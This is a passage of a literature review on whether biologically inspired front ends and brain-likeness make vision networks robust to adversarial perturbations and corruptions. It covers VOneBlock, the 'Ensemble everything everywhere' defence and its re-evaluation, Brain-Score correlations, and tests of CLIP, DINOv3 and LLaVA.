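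AutoAttack should be a harder test than plain PGD, and it was for the adversarially trained network. But it found far fewer errors than plain PGD for every network with noise, so the VOneBlock appears to match adversarial training if only the AutoAttack results are considered. One possible reason is that AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its steps by comparing loss values and returns to the best point so far, but in a noisy network a high loss may just be due to chance.

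The row with fixed random filters adds a control missing from the original VOneNet experiments, which tested added noise only in an ordinary network with learned filters. With the same kind of noise, V1-like filters scored 9.5% under PGD and random ones almost nothing, so the shape of the filters matters. But tuning them to monkey recordings seems unnecessary, because the scattering transform, whose design uses no neural data, was twice as robust under PGD as the V1-like filters at similar clean accuracy. It filters an image with small wave patterns at several scales and orientations. These look much like Gabor filters, so the result isn't evidence against cortex-like filtering. The scattering transform also outputs an 8 × 8 grid where the VOneBlock outputs 32 × 32, and the extra pooling could account for some of the difference.

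Su and Kempe also conclude that the VOneBlock needs noise that grows with a unit's response, because uniform noise left it with almost no robustness to PGD. Their uniform noise was much too weak to support that conclusion. By their formula, V1-like noise has a standard deviation of √0.07/0.35, or about 0.76, even when a unit's response is zero, while the strongest uniform noise they tried in the VOneBlock was 0.35. On ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues found that uniform noise worked about as well as V1-like noise.

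These results come from a very small network and 32 × 32 images, so they don't show how VOneResNet50 would do on ImageNet. Shah and Raj provide some indication by testing a ResNet on full-size images, using APGD with L∞ budgets up to about 2/255 and similar L2 attacks. On Ecoset, accuracy under attack averaged 0.8% for the ordinary network, 16.1% with a VOneBlock, 23.8% with their own R-Blur and 47.5% with adversarial training. The order was the same on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network had an advantage because its training perturbations were much like those in the tests, but that can't explain all of its lead.

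Shah and Raj point out that R-Blur's blur and loss of colour are differentiable and involve no randomness, and that running the attack for more than 25 steps barely lowered accuracy. Given Boytsov and colleagues' result, differentiability offers little reassurance. The certified accuracy they measured for R-Blur with randomized smoothing is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how good the attacker is.

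### A defence inspired by eye movements

Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, so the brain never receives a still image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggest in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that this makes vision more robust. Their classifier receives four versions of an image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour.

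The other half of the design is a rule called CrossMax, which combines separate predictions from several layers of the network and isn't modeled on the eye. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or category can dominate, then takes a middle-ranked score for each category, such as the third highest. If five layers give "cat" rescaled scores of 0, −1, −2, −5 and −6, the result is −2. To change it, an attacker has to change several layers' predictions, but the gradient of that score mainly reflects the layer that came third, and a small step may put another layer third.

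Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Large perturbations also turned images into recognizable examples of the target category. Many researchers take this as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the public version of the defence and attacked it in stages. The attacks in the fourth, fifth and sixth rows each extend the PGD attack in the row before.

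| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

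Bypassing CrossMax, a rule for combining scores, caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, so much of the apparent robustness came from that rule rather than from any eye-like component. The multi-resolution input also provides little protection, since the whole system keeps only about 11% accuracy. With 100 test images, sampling error could easily shift each figure by several points, but not by as much as fifty.

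Zhang and colleagues also checked the original attack with a unit test. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. That result would have been a clear warning before publication.

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the perturbation budget to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

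With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that combines more layers. The two sides' figures are now close, and both are far below the original 48%. Fort adds that some successful attacks also fooled a lecture audience, who chose from a short list and mistook a perturbed house for a road and a perturbed sea for a mountain. Two tiny pictures and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything recognizable.

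### Does biology add anything to adversarial training?

Adversarial training improved a lot while these front ends were being developed. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. By 2024 the record was about 73% on CIFAR-10 and about 42% on CIFAR-100, judging by the margins Fort and Lakshminarayanan report over earlier work.

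Neural-data regularization is further behind adversarial training. Networks regularized with neural data usually have no noise or fixed filter at the input, so gradient masking is less of a concern, but their gains are small. In Li and colleagues' mouse experiment, the perturbations needed to fool the adversarially trained network were more than eight times as large as those needed to fool the network trained with mouse data.

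Biological methods would still be worth having if they made an adversarially trained network more robust. Dapello and colleagues suggest combining the VOneBlock with adversarial training, but did not test the combination. It seems promising partly because the VOneBlock isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. VOneResNet50 outperformed their network adversarially trained on L∞ attacks over a considerable range of small perturbation budgets, especially under the L1 norm.

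The results for other input stages are less encouraging. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding light adversarial training to their defence. They did not release those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them, and the scores come from the same AutoAttack suite that overstated the robustness of the public CIFAR-10 version by about 50 points. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports that adversarial training made a network with random input transformations more robust on CIFAR-10, but this does not show whether the transformations make an adversarially trained network more robust.

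An input stage may even make an adversarially trained network less robust. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net, a defence that randomly removes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Adversarial training raised its accuracy at 8/255 from 18.2% to 26.3%, but an adversarially trained network without ME-Net scored 44.0%. The networks differed in other ways, so ME-Net's reconstruction may not be the cause. A proper test of the VOneBlock would be to adversarially train the same network with and without it, then attack both using averaged gradients, with the noise on and off.

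## Are models that predict brain responses better also more robust?

Networks that predict V1 responses better tend to be more robust to very small adversarial perturbations, partly because adversarial training improves both. The relationship is much weaker, and sometimes reversed, for later visual areas and for averages over many brain benchmarks. There is little evidence that it extends to common corruptions.

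Most of the evidence on this question comes from comparing existing networks, which can show that robustness and better prediction of brain responses occur together, but not that one causes the other. Training a network on neural data, by contrast, is an experiment, because researchers change one thing and measure the effect.

### The strong link with V1

VOneNet grew out of such a comparison. Dapello and colleagues measured how well 30 ImageNet networks explained the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons, and correlated this with the networks' accuracy under weak PGD attacks. Three of the networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

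| Comparison | Correlation with V1 explained variance |
|---|---|
| All 30 networks | 0.85 |
| Without the three adversarially trained networks | 0.73 |
| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 0.94 |
| Perturbations four times as large | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0.85 means that a straight line accounts for about 72% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The L∞ budget was only 1/1020, a quarter of the smallest difference between pixel values that an ordinary image file can store. Dapello and colleagues chose attacks this weak because stronger ones leave ordinary networks with similarly low accuracy, so there is little variation to explain.

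A few unusual networks can produce a high correlation. Suppose 27 ordinary networks explain about 30% of V1 variance and score about 20% under attack, with standard deviations of 2 and 5 points and no relationship between the two. Add three robust networks, with the same scatter, that explain 38% of the variance and score 60% under attack on average. The correlation across all 30 is then about 0.7, although it is zero within each group. It was therefore important to check the correlation in the real data without the three adversarially trained networks. It was 0.73, which shows that the relationship also holds among ordinary networks. This evidence is weaker than 27 data points would suggest, because many of the networks are variants of the same few designs.

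In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found a similar correlation of 0.77 using a different set of recordings, from 166 V1 neurons. Fourteen of their 40 networks came from robust training methods, so the difference between these and the other 26 could account for much of the correlation.

A good match to V1 doesn't guarantee robustness. VOneResNet50 is much more robust with its noise than without it, but it explains V1 responses about equally well either way. This is because researchers usually fit models to neurons' average responses, and the noise doesn't change a unit's average.

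### Robust training improves the match to V1

Training a network to be more robust can also make it better at predicting brain responses. Kong and colleagues compared standard ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 networks with adversarially trained versions of each. The adversarially trained versions predicted V1 responses significantly better, and the improvement held across a wide range of training perturbation sizes. Because the networks in each pair share an architecture, this comparison is better evidence of causation than a correlation across unrelated networks.

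Spatial frequency preferences are one possible reason for the link. When Kong and colleagues showed the networks small striped patches, many units in the ordinary networks responded most to the finest stripes, which few V1 cells prefer. The robust networks had more units that preferred middle frequencies, around 3 cycles per degree. Across the 40 networks, similarity to V1's frequency preferences correlated at 0.54 with adversarial accuracy and at 0.66 with how well the network predicted V1 responses.

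We can estimate how much of the main correlation would remain among networks with the same frequency score. Writing A for adversarial accuracy, V for V1 predictivity and S for the frequency score, the partial correlation is

(r_AV − r_AS · r_VS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_VS²)) = (0.772 − 0.544 × 0.663) / √(0.704 × 0.560) ≈ 0.65.

Frequency preferences therefore seem to explain only part of the link. They could explain more than this calculation suggests, because a single score is a rough summary of how a network responds to different frequencies.

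Kong and colleagues also tested a theory about how a population of neurons divides its activity between coarse and fine features. Principal component analysis breaks the population's responses into independent patterns, ordered by how much they vary from image to image. In V1, the variance of the nth pattern is roughly proportional to

n^(−α), with α ≈ 1.

With α = 1, the hundredth pattern varies a hundredth as much as the first. With α = 0.5, it varies a tenth as much, so far more of the population's activity represents fine detail. The theory predicts that when α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause very large changes in the responses.

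Adversarial training raised the exponent α in both ResNets, as the theory predicts, but left it far below 1. Across all 40 networks, α correlated only weakly with adversarial accuracy (0.36), and this result depended on which regression method Kong and colleagues used to choose the V1-like layer. The exponent is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of one network than for ranking different architectures.

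*Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) tested several versions of ResNet-50 and found that training on images with random noise improved V1 predictions, as adversarial training does. The table shows three of these versions, attacked with a very small L2 budget of 0.1.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean images | Under attack |
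|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.4% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial training (L2 budget of 3) | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Training with a medium amount of noise | 23.8% | 22.2% |

The last network predicted V1 responses better than versions trained with less or more noise. The attack lowers its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it recognizes fewer than half as many attacked images as the standard network does. It therefore counts as robust if we measure the accuracy lost under attack, but not if we measure the accuracy that remains.

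The curvature of a network's responses to film tracked V1 predictivity more closely than robustness did. As a film plays, the responses trace a path, and the angle between one step and the next measures how sharply the path bends. If the responses to three successive frames are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the path turns by 90 degrees, whereas a last response of (2, 0) would make it straight. Earlier experiments found that the paths of natural films are about 10 degrees straighter in V1 than in the original pixels.

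Toosi and Issa found similar straightening in the layers of robust networks that best predicted V1. But VOneResNet50, which resists small adversarial attacks, straightened its representations of films only in its front end. Networks can therefore become more robust without acquiring this feature of biological vision.

### Averages over many brain benchmarks

The strong V1 correlation largely disappears when researchers average over many kinds of brain data. Hoak and colleagues measured the accuracy of 144 models under AutoAttack and compared it with the models' scores on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each average of those scores explains.

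| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The smallest budget is the same L∞ budget that Dapello and colleagues used, so larger perturbations can't explain the drop from 72% to 9%. Averaging scores across brain areas probably explains some of it. Suppose robustness correlates at 0.7 with a V1 score and not at all with scores for V2, V4 and IT. If the four scores are independent and have equal variance, their average correlates with robustness at 0.35. The V1 score alone would then explain 49% of the variation in robustness, and the average only 12%.

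The choice of models also affects the correlation. Hoak and colleagues' set is more varied, with vision transformers and networks trained without labels as well as ordinary CNNs. It also leaves out the VOne models, which could weaken the correlation because those models both match V1 well and resist small attacks.

Engineering benchmarks predicted robustness best at the smallest attack budget, but they mostly measure how accurately a model classifies clean, distorted or unfamiliar images. A more accurate model starts with more correct answers, so it can easily score higher under a very weak attack without resisting attacks any better. At 1/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no accuracy left. The remaining variation in accuracy is probably mostly between specially trained models and the rest, and none of the three averages explains a statistically significant share of it.

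Some individual benchmarks did better than the averages:

- At small and medium budgets, the neural benchmarks most closely related to robustness came from V4 and IT.
- At the largest budget, the best neural benchmark measured V2 responses to natural-looking textures.
- Neural benchmarks based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations.
- Among the engineering benchmarks, a preference for an object's shape over its texture was the best predictor at the largest budget.

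Hoak and colleagues call the best correlations strong, but the colour scale on their chart of all the benchmarks runs only from about −0.4 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the models' rankings. Picking the best of 105 benchmarks also makes chance findings likely, since about five would pass the usual test of statistical significance at each budget even if none were related to robustness. The V2 result still needs testing on new models, but it is more credible than most because it resembles the V1 finding, which also came partly from texture images.

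Hoak and colleagues suggest that optimizing models for these benchmarks could make them more robust. The correlations alone can't show this, because a network could learn to prefer shape in a way that improves its benchmark score without making it any more resistant to attacks.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

The best evidence on common corruptions comes from only a few networks. In Dapello and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained networks explained V1 responses better than any of the ordinary networks, but the one they tested on corruptions did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Removing the noise from VOneResNet50 slightly improved its accuracy on corruptions and barely changed how well it matched V1. V1 predictivity is therefore an unreliable guide to corruption robustness, although a comparison among ordinary networks alone might still find a modest relationship.

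The evidence is broader for natural and texture-based shifts. In *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared 70 ImageNet-trained models with human fMRI responses to test whether models with higher effective robustness (accuracy above the usual trend on shifted images) were also more similar to the brain.

| Brain areas | Scans with natural images | Scans with synthetic images |
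|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Related to robustness under texture-based shifts | Related to robustness under texture-based shifts |
| V4 and IT | No relationship | Related to robustness |

The result for V1 and V2 makes sense because these areas respond to the local patterns that make up texture. The result for V4 and IT shows that whether a relationship appears can depend on which images people see in the scanner. One possible reason is that many features occur together in natural photographs. A model that recognizes a dog by its fur and another that recognizes it by its outline may both predict the brain's response to a photograph of a dog, but a carefully designed synthetic image could distinguish the two models.

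Choksi and colleagues presented these results in a conference abstract that gives no correlation sizes, so it is unclear how well brain similarity predicts robustness. The consistent result for early areas concerns changes in texture and may not apply to new viewpoints or other natural shifts.

### Later areas and the most accurate networks

Improving a network's object recognition used to improve its match to IT, but that relationship has reversed among the most accurate networks. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) examined Brain-Score results and found that IT predictivity rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, then fell. At 70% accuracy, the best models explained roughly half of the variance in neurons' responses.

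A similar reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural pictures. On this test, EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, matched IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. A third comparison used maps of the image regions that people considered important for recognizing an object. An adversarially trained network matched these maps best, and more accurate networks matched them less well.

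The trend lines follow the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, so they don't imply that every accurate network is a poor model of IT. Linsley and colleagues suggest that accurate networks increasingly use features that people don't rely on, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to focus on the image regions people choose improved their match to IT and made their sensitivity to adversarial attacks more human-like, so a network can be accurate and still match the brain well.

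Two variables can be closely related but have zero correlation if one rises and then falls as the other increases. Suppose five networks have ImageNet accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and explain 30%, 40%, 50%, 40% and 30% of IT variance, respectively. Accuracy determines IT predictivity exactly, but the correlation between them is zero. The correlation would be 1 across only the first three networks and −1 across only the last three.

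This matters for robustness because accuracy on naturally shifted images usually rises with ordinary accuracy. Among the most accurate networks, those that do best on these images may therefore match IT worse, simply because both are correlated with ordinary accuracy.

A different measure of brain-likeness also falls as accuracy rises. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared the evidence in brains and networks for choosing between two categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in the recorded brain responses that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction measures how car-like or plane-like it is. They did the same for a network's second-to-last layer and correlated the two sets of positions within each category.

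This correlation is high if the same cars look unusually plane-like to both the network and the monkey. It ignores differences in responses that don't affect the choice. The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques, with about 100 neurons per animal and 3,200 images in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
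| 9 adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). The adversarially trained networks matched slightly worse than the standard ones, even though adversarial training usually lowers ImageNet accuracy, which by this trend should go with a better match. Because the data came from only two monkeys and a small sample of neurons, the small differences between groups of networks are less certain than the large gap between networks and monkeys.

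These results suggest that robust training helps models predict responses in V1 but not in later areas. Toosi and Issa also found that robust networks' advantage in predicting neural responses declined from V1 towards IT. They attribute this partly to the networks' poorer object recognition, which matters more for predicting later areas.

Qian and colleagues also found that the adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, even though their architectures differed. Hoak and colleagues found that robust models also had similar scores across the Brain-Score benchmarks, and took this as evidence that particular kinds of brain-likeness lead to robustness. But if adversarial training pushes networks towards a common solution, the robust models could have similar scores because they share a training method, whether or not those kinds of brain-likeness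 make them robust.

### Accurate brain models can be fragile

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that a wide range of vision models predict responses in human visual cortex about equally well. With a linear readout fitted to their features, the best models predict a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain does in almost every region tested.

When scores differ this little, a real relationship with robustness can be hard to detect. Suppose the correlation between neural predictivity and robustness is r across a wide range of models. If we select models whose predictivity varies only u times as much, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation becomes

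r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.85 and u = 0.25, r′ is about 0.37. Predictivity would then explain 14% of the variation in robustness instead of 72%, even though the underlying relationship hadn't changed. A weak correlation among today's best models therefore doesn't show that brain-likeness and robustness are unrelated.

McNeal and Ratan Murty studied models of human brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. Each model combined a pretrained network with a readout fitted to fMRI responses. The researchers attacked the predicted response instead of the network's classification and measured the largest change they could cause in it, much as Guo and colleagues did for single sites in macaque IT.

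The 14 standard networks tested predicted responses in the brain areas about equally well. But image perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, could move a prediction far outside its normal range. Randomly rearranged versions of the same perturbations had little effect. Models built on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were much more stable and about as accurate on ordinary images.

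A model can accurately predict brain responses to ordinary images and still be fragile, because some patterns hardly vary across those images. Suppose a brain area's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the strength of a certain fine pattern has a standard deviation of 0.01 across natural images. If a model wrongly gives that pattern a weight of 10, the resulting error on natural images has a standard deviation of only 0.1, which lowers the explained variance by about one percentage point. But an attacker who adds the pattern at a strength of 0.5 shifts the prediction by 5, or five standard deviations of the area's responses.

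McNeal and Ratan Murty propose sensitivity to perturbations as a better way to tell brain models apart. In their conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, models differed more in sensitivity than in prediction accuracy (0.025 versus 0.002 on a normalized measure of spread). This larger spread alone doesn't make sensitivity a better measure of brain-likeness, because the study did not measure how the brain areas respond to the same perturbations. Guo and colleagues' recordings from monkey IT favour the robust models but don't show that more stability is always better.

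The same abstract reports that adversarial training made the brain models more stable but less accurate at predicting brain data. McNeal and Ratan Murty found little difference in accuracy. Neither result shows the clear improvement in prediction that robust training produced for V1.

Robust models may still capture something about later areas that prediction scores don't measure. Perturbations computed from one standard model had little effect on the others, which suggests that each relied on its own fragile patterns. Perturbations from robust models transferred better, and when made larger, they changed images in recognizable ways, such as making an image more face-like to raise the predicted response of a face area. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* supports this difference with experiments on monkeys. Its robust ResNet-50 controlled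 IT neurons more precisely than the standard one. The robust model strengthened object contours, including face-like curves, while the standard one mostly changed textures such as fur.

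## Do biological priors still help large pretrained models?

Researchers have hardly tested whether biological priors, meaning inductive biases that a designer builds in or takes from neural data, make large pretrained models more robust. These models already recognize corrupted and unusual photographs so well that a prior can add little there, but they still fail completely on adversarial perturbations too small to notice. In the clearest direct test, a pretrained transformer given a retina-like input was less than a percentage point more accurate than a matched control. The experiment did not measure robustness.

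Most of the gains in earlier experiments came from networks trained on CIFAR (50,000 training images), Tiny ImageNet (100,000) or ImageNet (about 1.2 million). CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and the DINO models learned from large collections of images without labels. Other systems use these models as backbones, which turn an image into features for tasks such as classification or answering questions. A prior matters most when many solutions fit the training data, so a gain seen with 50,000 images may disappear with hundreds of millions.

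### How much is left to fix on corruptions and natural shifts?

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, compares backbones by freezing them and training a linear classifier on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 and PE learned from images paired with text. In the last column, lower is better.

| Backbone | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
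| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| PE | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on this measure and misclassifies about 61% of corrupted images. If error scales with the score, DINOv3's 19.6 corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, or 84% accuracy. This conversion is rough because the score averages ratios, and DINOv3 also received larger images. Even so, corruption seems to lower DINOv3's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. EVResNet50, which simulates the retina and V1, reached only 41.9% accuracy on corrupted images.

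These figures strongly support the view that scale makes priors redundant for common corruptions. Web-scale datasets probably contain many blurred, badly lit and heavily compressed photographs, so a large model can learn from examples the robustness that a front end is designed to build in. The remaining 9-point gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet comes partly from unusual viewpoints, and there is no obvious way for a local edge filter to correct for those.

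Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of scale across 36 models. Despite the title, they did not compute perturbations from the models' gradients. They used random changes, translucent geometric patterns, pasted objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions. Their score is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, which fell with the number of training images n as

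failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(n).

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. Some of this improvement comes from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. In a separate fit, a tenfold increase in size lowered the failure rate by 13.4 percentage points. Data quality also matters. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, although SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as many images.

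Scale has not removed models' weakness to the geometric patterns. Six people choosing among ten categories stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque pattern, while several models became much less accurate with the faintest. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for three epochs, with patterns on half the images, made it much more robust. The improvement carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to those with new colours. A front end with a pathway that ignores colour might help with new colours, but Zimmerli and colleagues did not test one.

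Any biological prior also has to beat simple fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 blurred images. Accuracy on new blurred images rose, most after training with the strongest blur, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

### Human-like contrast perception without a built-in retina

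Large models also acquire some properties of early vision from photographs alone. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, gave 45 image encoders the kind of stimuli that vision scientists use with people. The encoders included versions of DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP. For each pair of images, Cai and colleagues measured the angle between the encoder's two feature vectors, F₁ and F₂:

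S = (1/π) arccos[(F₁ · F₂)/(‖F₁‖‖F₂‖)].

S is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. A cosine similarity of 0.99 gives an S of 0.045. If an encoder's sensitivity to contrast matches that of people, patterns that people can barely detect should all produce about the same small value of S.

The tests covered three abilities:

- Contrast detection is noticing a faint pattern on a plain background. People are most sensitive to stripes at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree.
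- Contrast masking is the way a strong background pattern makes an added pattern harder to see.
- Contrast matching is judging when coarse and fine stripes look equally strong. At high contrast, people judge this almost correctly whatever the stripe width.

Some DINOv2 and OpenCLIP variants matched human masking closely, in some cases as well as a model built to imitate low-level human vision. Both families roughly followed the human results for contrast matching. None of the encoders reproduced human contrast detection, although DINOv2 did respond most to a middle range of frequencies. OpenCLIP's sensitivity varied irregularly with frequency.

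The masking result is relevant to retina-like front ends because divisive normalization produces masking. Suppose a unit responds to contrast x with x²/(1 + x²). Adding one unit of contrast to a blank background raises the response from 0 to 0.50, but adding it to a background contrast of 4 raises the response only from 0.94 to 0.96. If a model has learned something similar from photographs, a hand-built normalization stage may repeat work that the network already does.

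Cai and colleagues suggest that models learn masking because natural images contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. Ordinary image files may also be too coarse to teach near-threshold detection. A single step in pixel value is often larger than the smallest contrast people can see, so Cai and colleagues had to modify the encoders to accept finer values.

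A variant's match to human vision seemed unrelated to its complexity or its performance on other tasks, so scale alone doesn't explain the similarities. In the experiments on recordings from IT, the most accurate networks matched the brain less well. Cai and colleagues did not measure robustness, but CLIP's behaviour under attack suggests that human-like contrast masking offers little protection.

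### Scale leaves adversarial fragility in place

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, attacked CLIP on 11 image datasets with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. CLIP classified each image by finding the category name whose text features best matched the image's features, without training on those datasets. The table gives average accuracy for the original model and three adversarially fine-tuned versions. TeCoA trains on category labels. FARE trains the model so that its features for an attacked image match the original model's features for the clean image. DAFT, Wang and colleagues' own method, adds captions to FARE's approach.

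| CLIP version | Clean images | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The original CLIP scored 0.0% on every dataset at both attack budgets, including ImageNet-R, where it recognized 87.4% of the unmodified renditions. In this large model, as in smaller ones, robustness to natural shifts therefore did not bring adversarial robustness. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) found the same collapse with only ten steps of PGD at 4/255, including on pictures of flowers, cars and aircraft.

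The weakness carries over to systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, uses CLIP as its visual backbone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial perturbations of 2/255 cut its average accuracy on four question-answering datasets from 55.3% to 2.5%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports a milder effect, with LLaVA losing at most 36 points and Llama 3.2 Vision levelling off after losing about 10. That study's attack was probably weaker, since LLaVA kept more of its accuracy under much larger perturbations. Llama's plateau is weak evidence of robustness, because a successful attack should do more damage as the perturbations grow.

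It isn't clear that larger pretrained backbones are more robust. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the smallest of three DINOv2 backbones detected defects best under a PGD attack at 8/255. The paper suggests that larger models amplify small changes because they have more layers. But earlier work had found that the smallest backbone was also best at this kind of task without an attack, so the result is weak evidence about how size affects robustness in general.

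Adversarially trained models do much better, but most were trained only on standard ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench ranking. The best, a large Swin transformer, has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. On average, the 30 models are 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same architecture. Only one used extra training data, and the newest dates from 2024, so the ranking gives little information about today's backbones pretrained on web-scale data.

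A biological prior might help even the robust models. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to generate their images keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but they matched people's choices on those images only at chance level. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice on the same images 85% to 87% of the time. The search for these images used no gradients, so gradient masking can't have affected it.

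A biological front end would also have to compete with adversarial fine-tuning, which takes fairly little compute. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on web images and their captions, using only two attack steps per batch. The model averaged 38.4% accuracy across the test datasets and three attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255. EVResNet50 did about as well on ImageNet under PGD at the same budget, but it was trained on ImageNet labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

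### The few direct tests

Blauch and colleagues connected their foveated sampler, FOVI, to two sizes of pretrained DINOv3. They ran the smaller one, ViT-S+, with several alternative inputs. The low-resolution versions all had the same kind of fine-tuning and received about 4,000 samples per view, compared with 50,176 pixels at full resolution.

| Input to DINOv3 ViT-S+ | One fixation | Three fixations |
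|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 79.4% | not tested |
| Foveated | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary low resolution | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| FOVI with almost no foveation | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Log-polar | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Foveation beats the control, the same backbone without the prior, by 0.7 points with one fixation and 0.9 with three. The larger ViT-H+ scored 84.4% with foveated input and 87.1% with full-resolution input. Blauch and colleagues didn't test this model with an ordinary low-resolution input, so its result shows that foveated input is efficient but not that it improves accuracy. They tested neither model on corruptions or adversarial perturbations.

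Published tests of V1-like or normalizing stages in front of large pretrained transformers are hard to find. Piper and colleagues and Barbulescu and colleagues put their front ends before CNNs and trained them on much smaller datasets. Other researchers have added noise or foveated token selection to transformers, but trained them on CIFAR-10 or a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The nearest evidence on contrast filtering comes from Stracke and colleagues, who found that SegFormer, a transformer, did worse on foggy street scenes with the filter than without it.

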